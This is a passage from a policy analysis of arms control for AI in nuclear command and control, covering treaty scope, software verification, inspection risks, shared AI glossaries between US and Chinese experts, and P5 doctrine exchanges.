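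Extending the ban to the tracking of nuclear launchers would be difficult because the same network is also used to find tanks and air defences. A government could promise not to track the launchers, but its satellites would still photograph them, and outsiders could not tell what the software did with the pictures.

### Where nuclear command ends

Nuclear command, the other half of the one-sentence treaty, is no easier to define. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. The other services have many more sensors and networks that are not officially part of nuclear command but feed or could feed information into it.

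American doctrine separates nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from the equipment, people and procedures that make this possible. It divides the first into five functions:

- force management, which includes maintaining the weapons;
- planning;
- situation monitoring, which includes collecting information on forces and "possible targets";
- decision-making;
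- force direction, which means carrying out the decision.

If a treaty used this list, the maintenance program would be part of nuclear command. The tracking network might be too, since a rival's launchers are possible targets. But the list in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review begins with detecting and characterising an attack, and a treaty based on it could more easily leave out the tracking network. McDonnell and colleagues use a third list of eight functions of nuclear operations, which includes intelligence, surveillance and missile defence but has no entry for maintenance. All three lists are reasonable, but all are American, and rivals with different armed forces would have to agree on one.

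The Pentagon is also deliberately blurring the boundary between nuclear and conventional command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes its plan to link sensors and commanders across all the services and use AI to sort the information. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications.

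Shanahan is particularly worried about AI that influences nuclear decisions indirectly. For example, an image recognition program might wrongly label a column of trucks as missile launchers. An analyst puts the label in a report, a staff officer quotes the report, and the president hears that the enemy is moving its missiles. The program is part of conventional intelligence, and by then nobody may remember that software made the identification. To cover such a case, the treaty would have to regulate most of a country's military intelligence.

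Negotiators could instead attach a list of named systems to the treaty, much as START relied on lists of missile sites. This would settle most arguments about scope. But a rival's hackers could learn from the list which networks to attack, and each side would have reason to leave something out.

### Counting warheads and inspecting software

Inspectors could verify nuclear treaties because the treaties limited physical objects. Under the INF Treaty, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warhead arrangements, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz stress that trained experts can check such measurements against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to predict a neural network's behavior from its internal workings,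 but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

Software is also easy to copy and replace. Adding a warhead takes work on the missile itself, whereas a government can install a different program the day after an inspection. An agreement might let inspectors take a digital fingerprint of each program, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors could then check that the software was the same as last year without learning how it worked. But the fingerprint would not show what the software did, or whether officers were using a different program on another computer.

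*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying a pause in AI development, suggests declaring large computing centres and keeping training records that inspectors can audit. These measures suit limits on building the most powerful models, which require large amounts of computing power. They would help less in verifying a ban on AI in nuclear command, because a military could openly train a model for office work and then run a copy in a command centre.

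Detecting a violation is also useless if it happens too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites a 1989 American assessment of START that distinguished collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and having time to respond. Adding enough warheads to change the nuclear balance takes months or years, but a government could install forbidden software during a crisis and use it the same day.

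### The risk of letting inspectors in

Governments often refuse to give inspectors more access because of a trade-off described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but the same openness may help the other side win a war. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

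In their model, a government weighs what it can gain by cheating against what it loses if caught. The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out the model's discounting of the future. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 2 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would be worth 50 more than having no agreement. The expected gain from cheating is 20 per cent of 50, minus 2, which is 8. If keeping the agreement is worth 20 more than having none, the government will comply only if cheating carries at least a 40 per cent chance of losing the agreement, since 40 per cent of 20 is 8.

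Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns about a programme that succeeds. Successful programmes account for 20 of the 40 percentage points of detection required, so monitoring needs to catch only a quarter of the unsuccessful ones. But decision software might work for years without a rival noticing, in which case monitoring would have to provide the whole 40 per cent.

Governments often didn't need inspections when they could observe weapons from a distance. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to limit air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production. Satellites later let the United States and the Soviet Union count missile silos, but not the mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty.

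For those missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides agreed on more limited visits. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones, but nobody has yet built such a sensor for nuclear command software.

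The example closest to nuclear command may be Iraq in the 1990s. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal serious weapons work. Searching them thoroughly enough to rule out forbidden weapons would also have taught inspectors how to reach him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for this reason, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. An inspector looking for AI in a command centre could learn which sensors have blind spots, how officers authenticate orders and where the president would go in a war, so even a government complying with the ban would have good reasons to keep the inspector out.

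Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines which technologies make this problem worst. It rates 24 military technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and inspection is riskier when the technology is widely used, because inspectors see so much else. Technologies with both problems fall into what the paper calls a "dead zone", where almost every attempt at arms control has failed.

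Anti-satellite weapons are an example of how hard it can be to decide what a ban covers and to verify it. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban because it could approach satellites. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but couldn't find a way to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

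*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. That conclusion is convincing for the launcher-tracking network, because the network uses ordinary cameras, chips and image recognition, and inspecting it would expose a country's whole intelligence system.

The objection that inspections would reveal too much is less convincing for software that transmits launch orders, because that software has a single use. Vaynman and Volpe find that governments accepted intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear plants partly because nuclear technology was similarly specialised. An inspector in a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. But inspecting launch software would be riskier than inspecting power stations, because knowledge of a country's launch network could help a rival prevent retaliation.

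### Why governments wait

Governments might not want an agreement yet, even if they could verify one. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, last revised May 2026), Canfil asks why governments usually wait until at least one side has a weapon before limiting it. Canfil argues that secrecy explains more of this than the usual explanation, that nobody can foresee new dangers.

A government that leads in a new technology hides its work so that rivals can't copy it. Rivals hide theirs too, so the leader can't tell how close they are. It may think its lead is safe and see no reason to accept limits. By the time it learns that others have caught up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is in a competition it cannot win. According to Canfil, agreeing to limit a technology in advance appeals only to unusually farsighted governments that suspect their lead will be short.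 Canfil bases this on a formal model, case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on such agreements since 1850.

Another obstacle is that governments want to keep their options open while they are still learning how to use a technology, as Perry World House notes, citing Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*.

If Canfil is right, Washington would be most willing to limit launcher tracking when it expected China to match its software soon. Yet each government has reason to hide the progress that would persuade the other to negotiate. AI inside nuclear command is a better candidate for early limits because the leading country's advantage is less clear. But the time to set limits in advance may already be passing, because the American nuclear command described AI as "now integral" to its mission in March 2026.

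### Narrower limits

There are several replies to this pessimism, and most of them begin by giving up the general ban.

One option is to limit conduct that others can see, whatever software is behind it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach to chemical and biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe note that it restricted only their use on the battlefield, which was the easiest part to observe. According to Saltini, China holds that nuclear powers should not use AI to help attack one another's nuclear forces or other strategic assets. Such a rule would address the launcher-tracking problem, which a ban on AI in nuclear command misses. However, it forbids only the attack, not the tracking, so it would do little to reassure a government that feared a first strike.

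Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the US-Soviet rules for encounters between ships at sea. Governments could make such an agreement without agreeing on what AI is. They would share information about how they deploy these systems, so that an accident would be less likely to escalate. For example, if an uncrewed vessel came close to a missile submarine, the two sides would have a channel for explaining whether it had malfunctioned.

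A second approach is to ban a single function. The simplest ban would cover software that sends a launch order without a person's approval. Governments could easily agree on what the clause meant, but it would cover none of the five systems above and would add little to the human control pledge except legal force. A stricter version could ban machine-learning software from deciding whether an attack is under way. This would address a more likely danger, but it would require governments to describe their warning systems to each other.

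An agreement on testing would be less intrusive. Perry World House points out that because AI comes largely from private companies, many of the standards and methods for testing it are already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programs. For instance, each government might promise to test its warning software against simulated false alarms like the one in 1983, and to describe the test but not the results. A rival couldn't confirm that the test had taken place. But armed forces already want this kind of testing, since Horowitz reports that difficulty in validating AI is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it.

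Shanahan proposes another rule that a government could adopt by itself, requiring staff to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear planning. The president would then know if a language model had written part of the briefing. If the rule also covered image recognition, it would deal with the trucks example better than a ban on AI in nuclear command, because the disclosure would stay attached to the information when it passed into nuclear command.

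All of these rules would need updating over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) therefore recommends clauses that anticipate change, or a permanent technical body that could revise verification measures. Either would help with a term like "machine learning", whose definition might soon be outdated. But governments would be giving the technical body some control over their most secret systems, and would probably insist on a veto.

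Whether governments can agree may depend on domestic politics as well as the technology. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

Lastly, Perry World House argues that people exaggerate how quickly an agreement would become outdated. It says the important factor is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which depends on training, doctrine and routine. That pace is slow enough, it argues, for an agreement to govern capabilities that will keep changing for years.

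The argument is strongest for nuclear command, where commanders are cautious and an error could be catastrophic. It is weaker for intelligence, where the Pentagon has been more eager to use AI and mislabeling a satellite picture usually does little harm. Once a tracking network is in service, its owner can also improve it by updating the software, without retraining an army. A treaty on nuclear command might therefore remain adequate for years while the launcher-tracking software that it didn't cover kept improving.

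## The P5 nuclear glossary and other shared vocabularies

Rivals that can't agree on limits sometimes start by agreeing on terms. For example, a joint committee of American and Chinese scientists compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. According to the National Academies, the American scientific body behind the project, this work led to an official glossary by the P5, the five recognised nuclear powers.

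### How the P5 wrote their glossary

The P5 set up a working group in 2011, and China coordinated it. Experts met in Beijing every September from 2012 to 2014. The group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) contains 227 terms, each defined in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The group started on a second edition in 2019, met three times in Beijing and once in London, and finished in 2021. The new edition (2022) adds 60 terms. The P5 (2021) submitted it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference as a joint working paper, through China's mission to the UN.

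The group worked by consensus, so any of the five governments could keep a term out. The forewords state that the definitions have no legal status and do not commit anyone in later negotiations. A government could therefore accept a definition and go on using the word differently in its own doctrine. This freedom made agreement easier, as it did for the Geneva group's description of autonomous weapons, but agreeing also required very little of the governments.

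### What the 2022 edition defines

Most of the 60 terms are technical, such as tritium, boiling water reactor and spent fuel storage. Only three come under the heading "strategic policy":

- De-target: a way to reduce risk by not aiming missiles at any state's territory in peacetime.
- Nuclear declaratory policy: the policy on nuclear forces that a government announces in public statements and documents.
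- Positive security assurances: a nuclear-weapon state's promise to help a non-nuclear member of the treaty that suffers, or faces a threat of, aggression with nuclear weapons.

The index of the 2015 P5 nuclear glossary does not include strategic stability, deterrence or AI. The only entry under strategic policy is nuclear parity, defined as the perception that two countries' nuclear forces are roughly equal in quantity, quality and effectiveness. That is an odd term to start with, because two equal forces can still be unstable, and China, Britain and France have much smaller arsenals than the United States and Russia. PIR Center's *Assessing the role of nuclear P5 in ensuring strategic stability* (2022) found that the five states still had no common understanding of strategic stability.

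Neither foreword lists terms that the group considered and dropped, so it is unclear whether one government proposed "strategic stability" and another refused, or whether none proposed it. The group seems to have become less ambitious. In 2015 the five governments intended to "revise and update" the glossary eventually, but in 2022 they promised only to continue discussing the topics in it.

Some of the technical entries would still be useful in an agreement on AI. The governments have defined a mobile missile launcher, a definition they would need for any rule against tracking one. They have also defined an "information barrier", equipment or a procedure that lets inspectors take the measurement they need without learning other secrets. With a suitable barrier, an inspector in a command centre might confirm that a program matched the one its owner had declared and learn nothing else.

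The glossary's four language versions don't always match. Where the English text refers to an international "arrangement", the French text often adds that it is legally non-binding. In the 2015 edition, the English definition of "nuclear stockpile stewardship" describes a programme that any country might have, but the French heading describes it as an American programme.

"Safety" and "security" caused a different problem because Chinese often uses one word, *anquan*, for both. In English, nuclear safety is mostly about accidents and nuclear security about theft or attack. The glossary's Chinese text uses *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security, but it uses *anquan* for "security" in the entry on transparency measures, where the word has its general meaning. The same ambiguity affects AI. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February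 2025, a Chinese translation of the name could have stayed the same.

### Deterrence and compellence

Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University, named several terms missing from the first edition that he thought critical to understanding how Chinese and American views differ, including "deterrence" and "compellence." The Diplomat reported that he defined deterrence as using nuclear weapons to preserve the status quo and compellence as using them to change it.

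The usual Chinese translation of "deterrence" is *weishe*, which roughly means overawing someone with force and can cover both preventing an adversary from acting and compelling it to act. An American official who says that US nuclear weapons are for deterrence probably means to reassure, but a Chinese listener may understand that Washington intends to use them to coerce other countries.

A separate Chinese word for compellence would solve only part of the problem. Li argued that deterrence and compellence may be impossible to tell apart in practice, because large conflicts grow out of smaller ones. He gave the example of a country that responds to a conventional attack with a nuclear threat.

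Agreeing on definitions of deterrence and compellence doesn't settle whose version of the status quo counts. Suppose two countries claim the same island, and the one that holds it threatens a nuclear strike if the other lands troops. This is deterrence. The troops land anyway, and a week later the first country threatens a nuclear strike unless they leave. The first country would still call this deterrence, because it wants to restore the status quo of the week before. The second country, which now holds the island, would call it compellence. If the second country believes the island was always its own, it may have seen even the first threat as coercion.

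The difference could also affect an agreement on AI, such as a promise that "neither side will use AI to undermine the other's nuclear deterrent". An American might read this as protecting each country's ability to retaliate. If the Chinese text used *weishe*, an official in Beijing might ask whether China had agreed to respect American nuclear threats over Taiwan. The drafters could avoid the problem by writing "the other's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack", which would depend much less on the translator's choice of words.

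"Arms race" is one of two other terms Li raised that bear on AI. Americans tend to think of an arms race as each side building weapons in response to the other, while China, he said, sees it as a competition for global hegemony. This may explain how China can promise not to take part in an AI arms race while developing military AI according to its own needs. By the Chinese meaning, China could match American programmes and still keep the promise as long as it wasn't seeking hegemony, but by the American meaning, matching them would break it.

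The other term was "threat". According to Li, the United States sees a threat only where a country has both the ability and the intention to do harm, while China treats any potentially dangerous situation as a security challenge. His example was an American nuclear warhead designed to penetrate underground targets. The United States thought it posed no threat to China because it was meant for North Korea, but China objected that it made the use of nuclear weapons more likely. The two governments could have the same argument about software built to find North Korean missile trucks, since it might find Chinese ones too.

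### The US-Russian cyber list

Earlier American and Russian attempts to write a joint cyber glossary stalled for more than a decade on the first term, "cybersecurity". The Americans treated it as a separate subject, while the Russians considered it an inseparable part of information security, which in Russian usage also covers hostile messages and propaganda. The EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity* describes how experts convened by the think tank and Moscow State University's Information Security Institute got past this disagreement in 2011.

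They solved this by treating "cyber" as a subset of "information", which let them define terms about computers and networks without deciding whether propaganda was a security problem of the same kind. They studied how people used each term, consulted existing dictionaries, argued over the wording, and agreed on 20 terms, each defined in both English and Russian. Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011) quotes the definition of cyberspace, which begins "an electronic medium through which information is".

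The group then turned to harder terms, such as information security, information aggression and information superiority. Valery Yaschenko, who led the Russian side, told a meeting hosted by the EastWest Institute that people around the world were already using the first list, though he didn't say who. He wanted to give future negotiators a concise dictionary in several languages. In 2014, the EastWest Institute's *Critical Terminology Foundations 2* announced a second list, which added 20 terms. Yaschenko said the aim was clear "political" definitions that avoided technical and scientific arguments.

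The same approach might work for strategic stability. Negotiators could start by defining the absence of incentives to strike first, and treat it as one part of the wider condition that Russia and China describe. Russian diplomats might resist, since they have insisted on considering every factor "without exception". But they would not have to give up their wider meaning, just as the Russian cyber experts did not.

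### Two glossaries of AI terms

The closest test for AI is the unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began in October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation, said at a Brookings Institution (2025) event that the lack of shared definitions had limited how well the two sides understood each other. The two sides therefore decided to write a glossary.

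The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. According to CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024), 25 terms received "joint interpretation". That probably means that both sides interpreted the same 25 terms, not that they agreed on 25 definitions, because they later published two separate glossaries. Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that when the experts discussed the first six terms in February 2024, they chose to compare the definitions their own governments had published rather than look for the "lowest common denominator".

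The American half is the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese half is CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Both sides have since added terms about AI risks. At a meeting in February 2025 they proposed 20 such terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In January 2026 each side published an entry on "loss of control", the Chinese one in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

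| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | Either unacceptable, if it meets China's five criteria, or acceptable, if it stays under human control |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful; the weapon is tested and they are trained | People confirm critical steps, including the moment before a strike |
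| Decision point | A time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision | No exact equivalent; the nearest term is the commander's decision-making |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | The system does not follow the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

Neither the American nor the Chinese definitions are consistently stricter. By the American definitions, the Harpy, an Israeli flying bomb that finds enemy radars by itself, is an autonomous weapon, but its operators might still have meaningful human control if they knew enough about the area and the radars in it before launch. By the Chinese definitions, it is not an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because it doesn't meet all five criteria, but it lacks meaningful human control because nobody confirms the target just before the strike. The Chinese experts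 add that meaningful human control is a scholars' concept and not an official military term, so the Chinese government may not accept their reading of it.

The differing entries on loss of control could cause trouble in a real incident. Suppose the two governments promised to warn each other whenever either lost control of a military AI system. A fault then sends an American surveillance drone towards the Chinese coast, and its operators notice and switch it off. This is a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the drone was not doing what people intended, but it may not be one under the American definition, because the operators could still stop it. Beijing would expect a warning that Washington did not think it had to send.

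The Chinese entry, from CISS, is also wider because it includes the danger that terrorists could learn from an AI system how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The American definition would probably not cover this, because the system might be doing exactly what its user asked.

Strategic stability is one of the nine terms the American experts added in March 2025. They define it as an "impermanent condition" in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. This is closer to Warner's second level, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, than to the 1990 test. The American definition covers any war and doesn't mention nuclear weapons or arms races. Under this definition, two countries whose submarines guaranteed retaliation would still have an unstable relationship if one could gain by seizing an island from the other.

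Most entries in the American glossary quote government documents, but the one on strategic stability has no citation. The experts may have had nothing suitable to quote, since the Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2010 and 2022 did not define the term. The experts' definition isn't official, and the Brookings Institution notes that government policy would override it.

By June 2026 the dialogue had held 14 rounds. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite its three reports on terminology as part of the background to the government talks on AI that Beijing and Washington had just agreed to start. They credit the reports with deepening mutual understanding, which is a more general benefit than officials adopting a definition. One of the contributors, Sun Chenghao, would like to extend the promise of human control from nuclear weapons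 to other strategic systems, and suggests that unofficial talks could begin to define which ones.

### Would a shared AI vocabulary help?

The best argument for a shared vocabulary is that it could help prevent misunderstandings like the one in the drone example. Officials in a crisis may have only minutes to interpret a message, and may not discover in time that the other side means something else by "control". The work is also inexpensive, and experts can do it while their governments are barely talking. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting through a pandemic and a change of American president.

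Critics can reply that common words may hide disagreement. The P5 leaders promised in 2022 to strengthen stability without defining it, and putting the word in a joint glossary might have made the promise look more solid than it was. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, adds that countries and companies now compete to define AI risk, each promoting the version that suits it. Dong nevertheless thinks this competition is better seen as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology than as an obstacle to governing it.

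One remedy is to record the disagreement in the entry. The P5 Working Group did this in 2015 with "nuclear disarmament", which can mean either the process that leads to a world without nuclear weapons or the end state after their elimination. A government that dismantles ten of its 1,000 warheads is disarming in the first sense but is far from disarmament in the second. The entry doesn't settle the dispute, but it lets readers ask which meaning a speaker intends. The parallel AI glossaries are more informative because they also show who uses each meaning.

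A more serious objection is that vagueness can help diplomacy. American and Soviet negotiators might not have issued a joint statement in 1990 if they had insisted on defining "an appropriate relationship" between offence and defence. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping could agree on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons partly because they didn't specify what control required. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had reached a similar understanding before they published any definitions.

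Asking governments for definitions too early could also harden their positions. If Russia had to write an official definition of strategic stability, it would probably include its full list of factors. Its diplomats would then find it harder to set some of those factors aside, as they did when they offered to keep New START's limits. Unofficial glossaries largely avoid this danger because no government has to defend them.

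Vague terms work well enough in a statement meant mainly to signal good intentions or keep talks going, but they work badly in a promise to warn, inspect or refrain from something, because somebody then has to decide whether a particular case is covered. Governments could reasonably leave "responsible AI" vague in a summit statement, but they would need to define "loss of control" before setting up a hotline for it.

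The third criticism is that glossaries settle the technical terms and leave the political ones unsettled. The P5 record largely supports this, since only four of the 287 terms in the two editions come under strategic policy. According to The Diplomat, some saw the project as a distraction, but Li Bin and Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, considered it a necessary step.

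Gottemoeller and Li have a point, because an agreement also needs defined technical terms, and inspectors who mean different things by "monitoring" will soon disagree. But in ten years and two editions of the glossary, the P5 defined neither deterrence nor strategic stability. Their separate exchanges about nuclear doctrine might be a better place to discuss such terms, because officials can explain how they use a word without having to agree on a definition.

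If the P5 ever write a third edition of the glossary, an entry for strategic stability could be modeled on the one for disarmament. It would give the 1990 and 2016 senses and name the governments that use each. Washington and Moscow could then cite either sense in any joint promise not to let AI undermine strategic stability. If they couldn't agree on which to cite, they would at least know before signing that they were promising different things.

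## Doctrine exchanges: from the Vienna seminars to the P5

In a doctrine exchange, officials from rival countries explain their military doctrines and question each other about them. They don't have to agree on a definition, and they accept no limits on weapons. The three main precedents are the seminars that European and North American states began in Vienna in 1990, the P5's meetings on nuclear doctrine, and the US-Russian dialogue of 2021-22.

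### The Vienna seminars

The first seminar ran from 16 January to 5 February 1990, a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. All 35 members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe took part, including the members of both Cold War alliances. The White House said in a statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) that military leaders would discuss their "national military policies, forces, and budgets". The official subject was conventional forces, but several speakers also explained what their countries' nuclear weapons were for.

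*Vojenská strategie* (Sládeček and Štěpánek, 1992), by two Czechoslovak reserve colonels, contains long extracts from the Western speeches. Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NATO planned to strike the successive waves of an attacking army because it was outnumbered and could not hold off fresh armoured forces. This explanation was useful because a Soviet planner might easily have taken weapons that reach far behind the front as preparation for an invasion. General Maurice Schmitt said that France's conventional forces were partly there to stop an enemy from getting around its nuclear deterrent. Britain's General Richard Vincent complained that the Warsaw Pact still had far more forces than it needed for defence. The heads of the Soviet and Czechoslovak general staffs also spoke.

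Participants said little about what they had learned. In Hansard's *Military Doctrines Seminar*, the British defence minister Archie Hamilton called it "an important and useful opportunity to exchange views" but did not name any view that had surprised him. The two colonels were more specific, writing that Czechoslovak accounts of Western doctrine had until recently been deliberately distorted. They printed the speeches to correct those accounts.

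The participants liked the first seminar enough to hold a second in 1991. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which had succeeded the Conference, more than 30 chiefs of staff came to the third in 1998, where one delegation spoke of "an era of partnership". Belarus.by lists further seminars in 2001, 2006 and 2011, and others followed in 2016 and 2021. By 2006 the agenda included international terrorism, which had little to do with the risk of war between the participants.

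In February 2021, for the first time in the seminar's history, Russia sent no high-level military delegation. Liechtenstein (2021), in *In Historical First, Russian High-Level Delegates Absent from OSCE Military Doctrine Seminar*, reports that Moscow blamed NATO exercises and intelligence flights near Russia's border. It had also complained of "monologues of an anti-Russian nature" and of topics that went beyond doctrine, including AI. Yet that December General Gerasimov wanted AI on the agenda of strategic stability talks. Moscow may have been willing to discuss AI, but not with more than 50 other states, most of them critical of Russia.

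### The P5 meetings

The P5 process grew out of a 2008 proposal by Des Browne, then Britain's defence secretary, that the five governments' nuclear laboratories meet to discuss how to verify disarmament. By the first conference, in London in September 2009, the five were also discussing how to share information about their doctrines.

In *Overcoming disunity*, Hoell and Persbo (2020) describe how a doctrine session works. Before a meeting that Britain convened in New York in October 2019, the five governments sent each other their doctrines. At the meeting, each gave a brief statement and the others asked questions. The organisers postponed a second session from that November to January 2020 because one country's experts were unavailable, and it had still not taken place by July. In the meantime, the five had agreed to make doctrine a permanent agenda item.

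The five did not publish the questions. Hoell and Persbo expected some to be about Russia's alleged readiness to "escalate to de-escalate", which means using a nuclear weapon to end a war on favourable terms. They also expected Russia to ask about new American low-yield weapons, and others to ask whether China's build-up was consistent with its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Their interviews show how a useful exchange on China might go. Chinese officials and experts said that China was modernising only to make sure it could retaliate. Western officials asked why, in that case, China had not joined the other four in announcing a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons. This is better than asking China to repeat that its intentions are peaceful, because it concerns something China could do differently if its explanation were true.

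After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, senior P5 officials nearly stopped meeting. Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025) that officials two levels lower kept meeting, mainly discussing nuclear posture and risk reduction. He calls these meetings the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts in those years. Some participants told him that these talks were often more substantive than the senior ones.

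China chaired a P5 expert meeting on nuclear doctrines in Dubai on 4 December 2024, about two weeks after Putin approved Russia's new nuclear principles. The five agreed that the discussion was "timely", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Chaired a P5 meeting on Nuclear Doctrines* (2024). The meeting was a good occasion to ask what Russia means by "reliable" information about an attack, but the Chinese statement mentions no such exchange.

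Britain took over as chair in September 2025. It had held two meetings, the latest in December 2025, according to its national report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). The meetings covered doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce it. Sahil Shah, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), found the doctrine exchanges useful for basic familiarity but "largely static". Governments gave formal presentations, which did little to test how others interpreted their forces.

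By 2026 Countryman was harsher, writing in the same European Leadership Network series that he saw "virtually no visible accomplishments" in recent years. He reported that China treats the P5 as an adequate substitute for direct security talks with Washington. When members of Congress asked in March 2026 whether the United States had sought direct talks with Russia or China, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said only that Washington planned to engage through the P5. Both governments were therefore relying on a forum that, as Shah points out, was not designed for negotiations.

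### The US-Russian dialogue of 2021-22

The dialogue that Biden and Putin announced in June 2021 was more ambitious, since it was supposed to prepare for arms control. Delegations led by Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, and Sergei Ryabkov met in Geneva in July and September. At the second meeting they set up two working groups. One would discuss "principles and objectives for future arms control", and the other "capabilities and actions with strategic effects".

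The division was sensible because the first group could have discussed the condition that the two sides want to preserve, and the second what could upset it. The second group's title covered actions as well as weapons, so it could also have discussed software that tracks missile launchers, or a cyber operation against a command network. The two governments did not publish a definition of "strategic effects", and the group would probably have had to debate its meaning first.

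The delegations met again in January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, and Moscow pressed its demand that NATO stop expanding. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The talks had lasted about seven months, too short to show whether the two groups could have narrowed any disagreement.

### Proposals to add AI

The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, made its proposal a few months before Biden and Putin announced their dialogue. In its final report of March 2021, it recommended that Washington discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with Russia in the strategic security dialogue that the two countries already had, and create an equivalent dialogue with China. (Beijing and Washington have since held separate talks on AI.)

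Boulanin and colleagues had named US-Russian talks on strategic stability as a possible forum in 2020, along with several regional organisations. They think exchanges matter especially for AI because a rival can't see it. A government cannot tell whether an opponent's air defences use machine learning or ordinary rules unless the opponent says so. They suggest that each government:

- publish its policy on how it will and will not use military AI, as the Pentagon did for autonomous weapons;
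- name an official whom other governments can contact about military AI, since responsibility is usually spread over several ministries;
- explain how AI fits into its plans for new nuclear forces, and how people control any AI in its warning systems;
- announce harmless activities that a rival might misread, such as tests of uncrewed craft or surveys of the seabed.

They would start with unofficial experts, then bring officials into the discussions, and leave negotiation to governments at the end.

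Another proposal builds on the Vienna Document, the European agreement that encourages states to hold the doctrine seminars. In a chapter of Friesendorf and Kartsonaki's *OSCE Insights* (2025), Nicolò Miotto argues that states could apply the document's existing transparency measures to military AI without waiting for a new version, which is unlikely while Russia is at war in Ukraine. His proposal covers AI in weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft, but not in nuclear command.

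Shah's proposal fits nuclear command best. He wants the P5 to bring technologists to their meetings and perhaps set up a working group on AI. He would also replace some presentations with exercises in which each government explains how it understands another's doctrine, and the other corrects any mistakes.

### What an AI session could cover

The P5 could set aside two days to discuss AI in nuclear forces. Each government would circulate a short paper in advance, with an official translation, and send an engineer as well as a diplomat. They could organise the discussion around four topics.

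| Topic | What each government would explain | A question a rival should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Barred functions | Which nuclear tasks it does not give to AI | Does the rule cover warnings and summaries, or only the launch order? |
| Testing | How it tests software before use and after each update | How many tests did you run, and how realistic were they? |
| Override | Who can reject the software's output, and how quickly | What happens if that person does nothing? |
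| Failure | Which failures it would report, and through which channel | How would we know that the message was genuine? |

The governments could begin discussing which functions are barred to AI with their promises of human control, then move on to related uses of AI. An American official might say that AI will never send a launch order. A Chinese official could then ask whether AI is allowed to rank the president's options, and whether the United States uses it to look for Chinese missile trucks. Washington would probably refuse to answer the second question, but by asking it China would put its main worry on record, which it has not done in its position papers.

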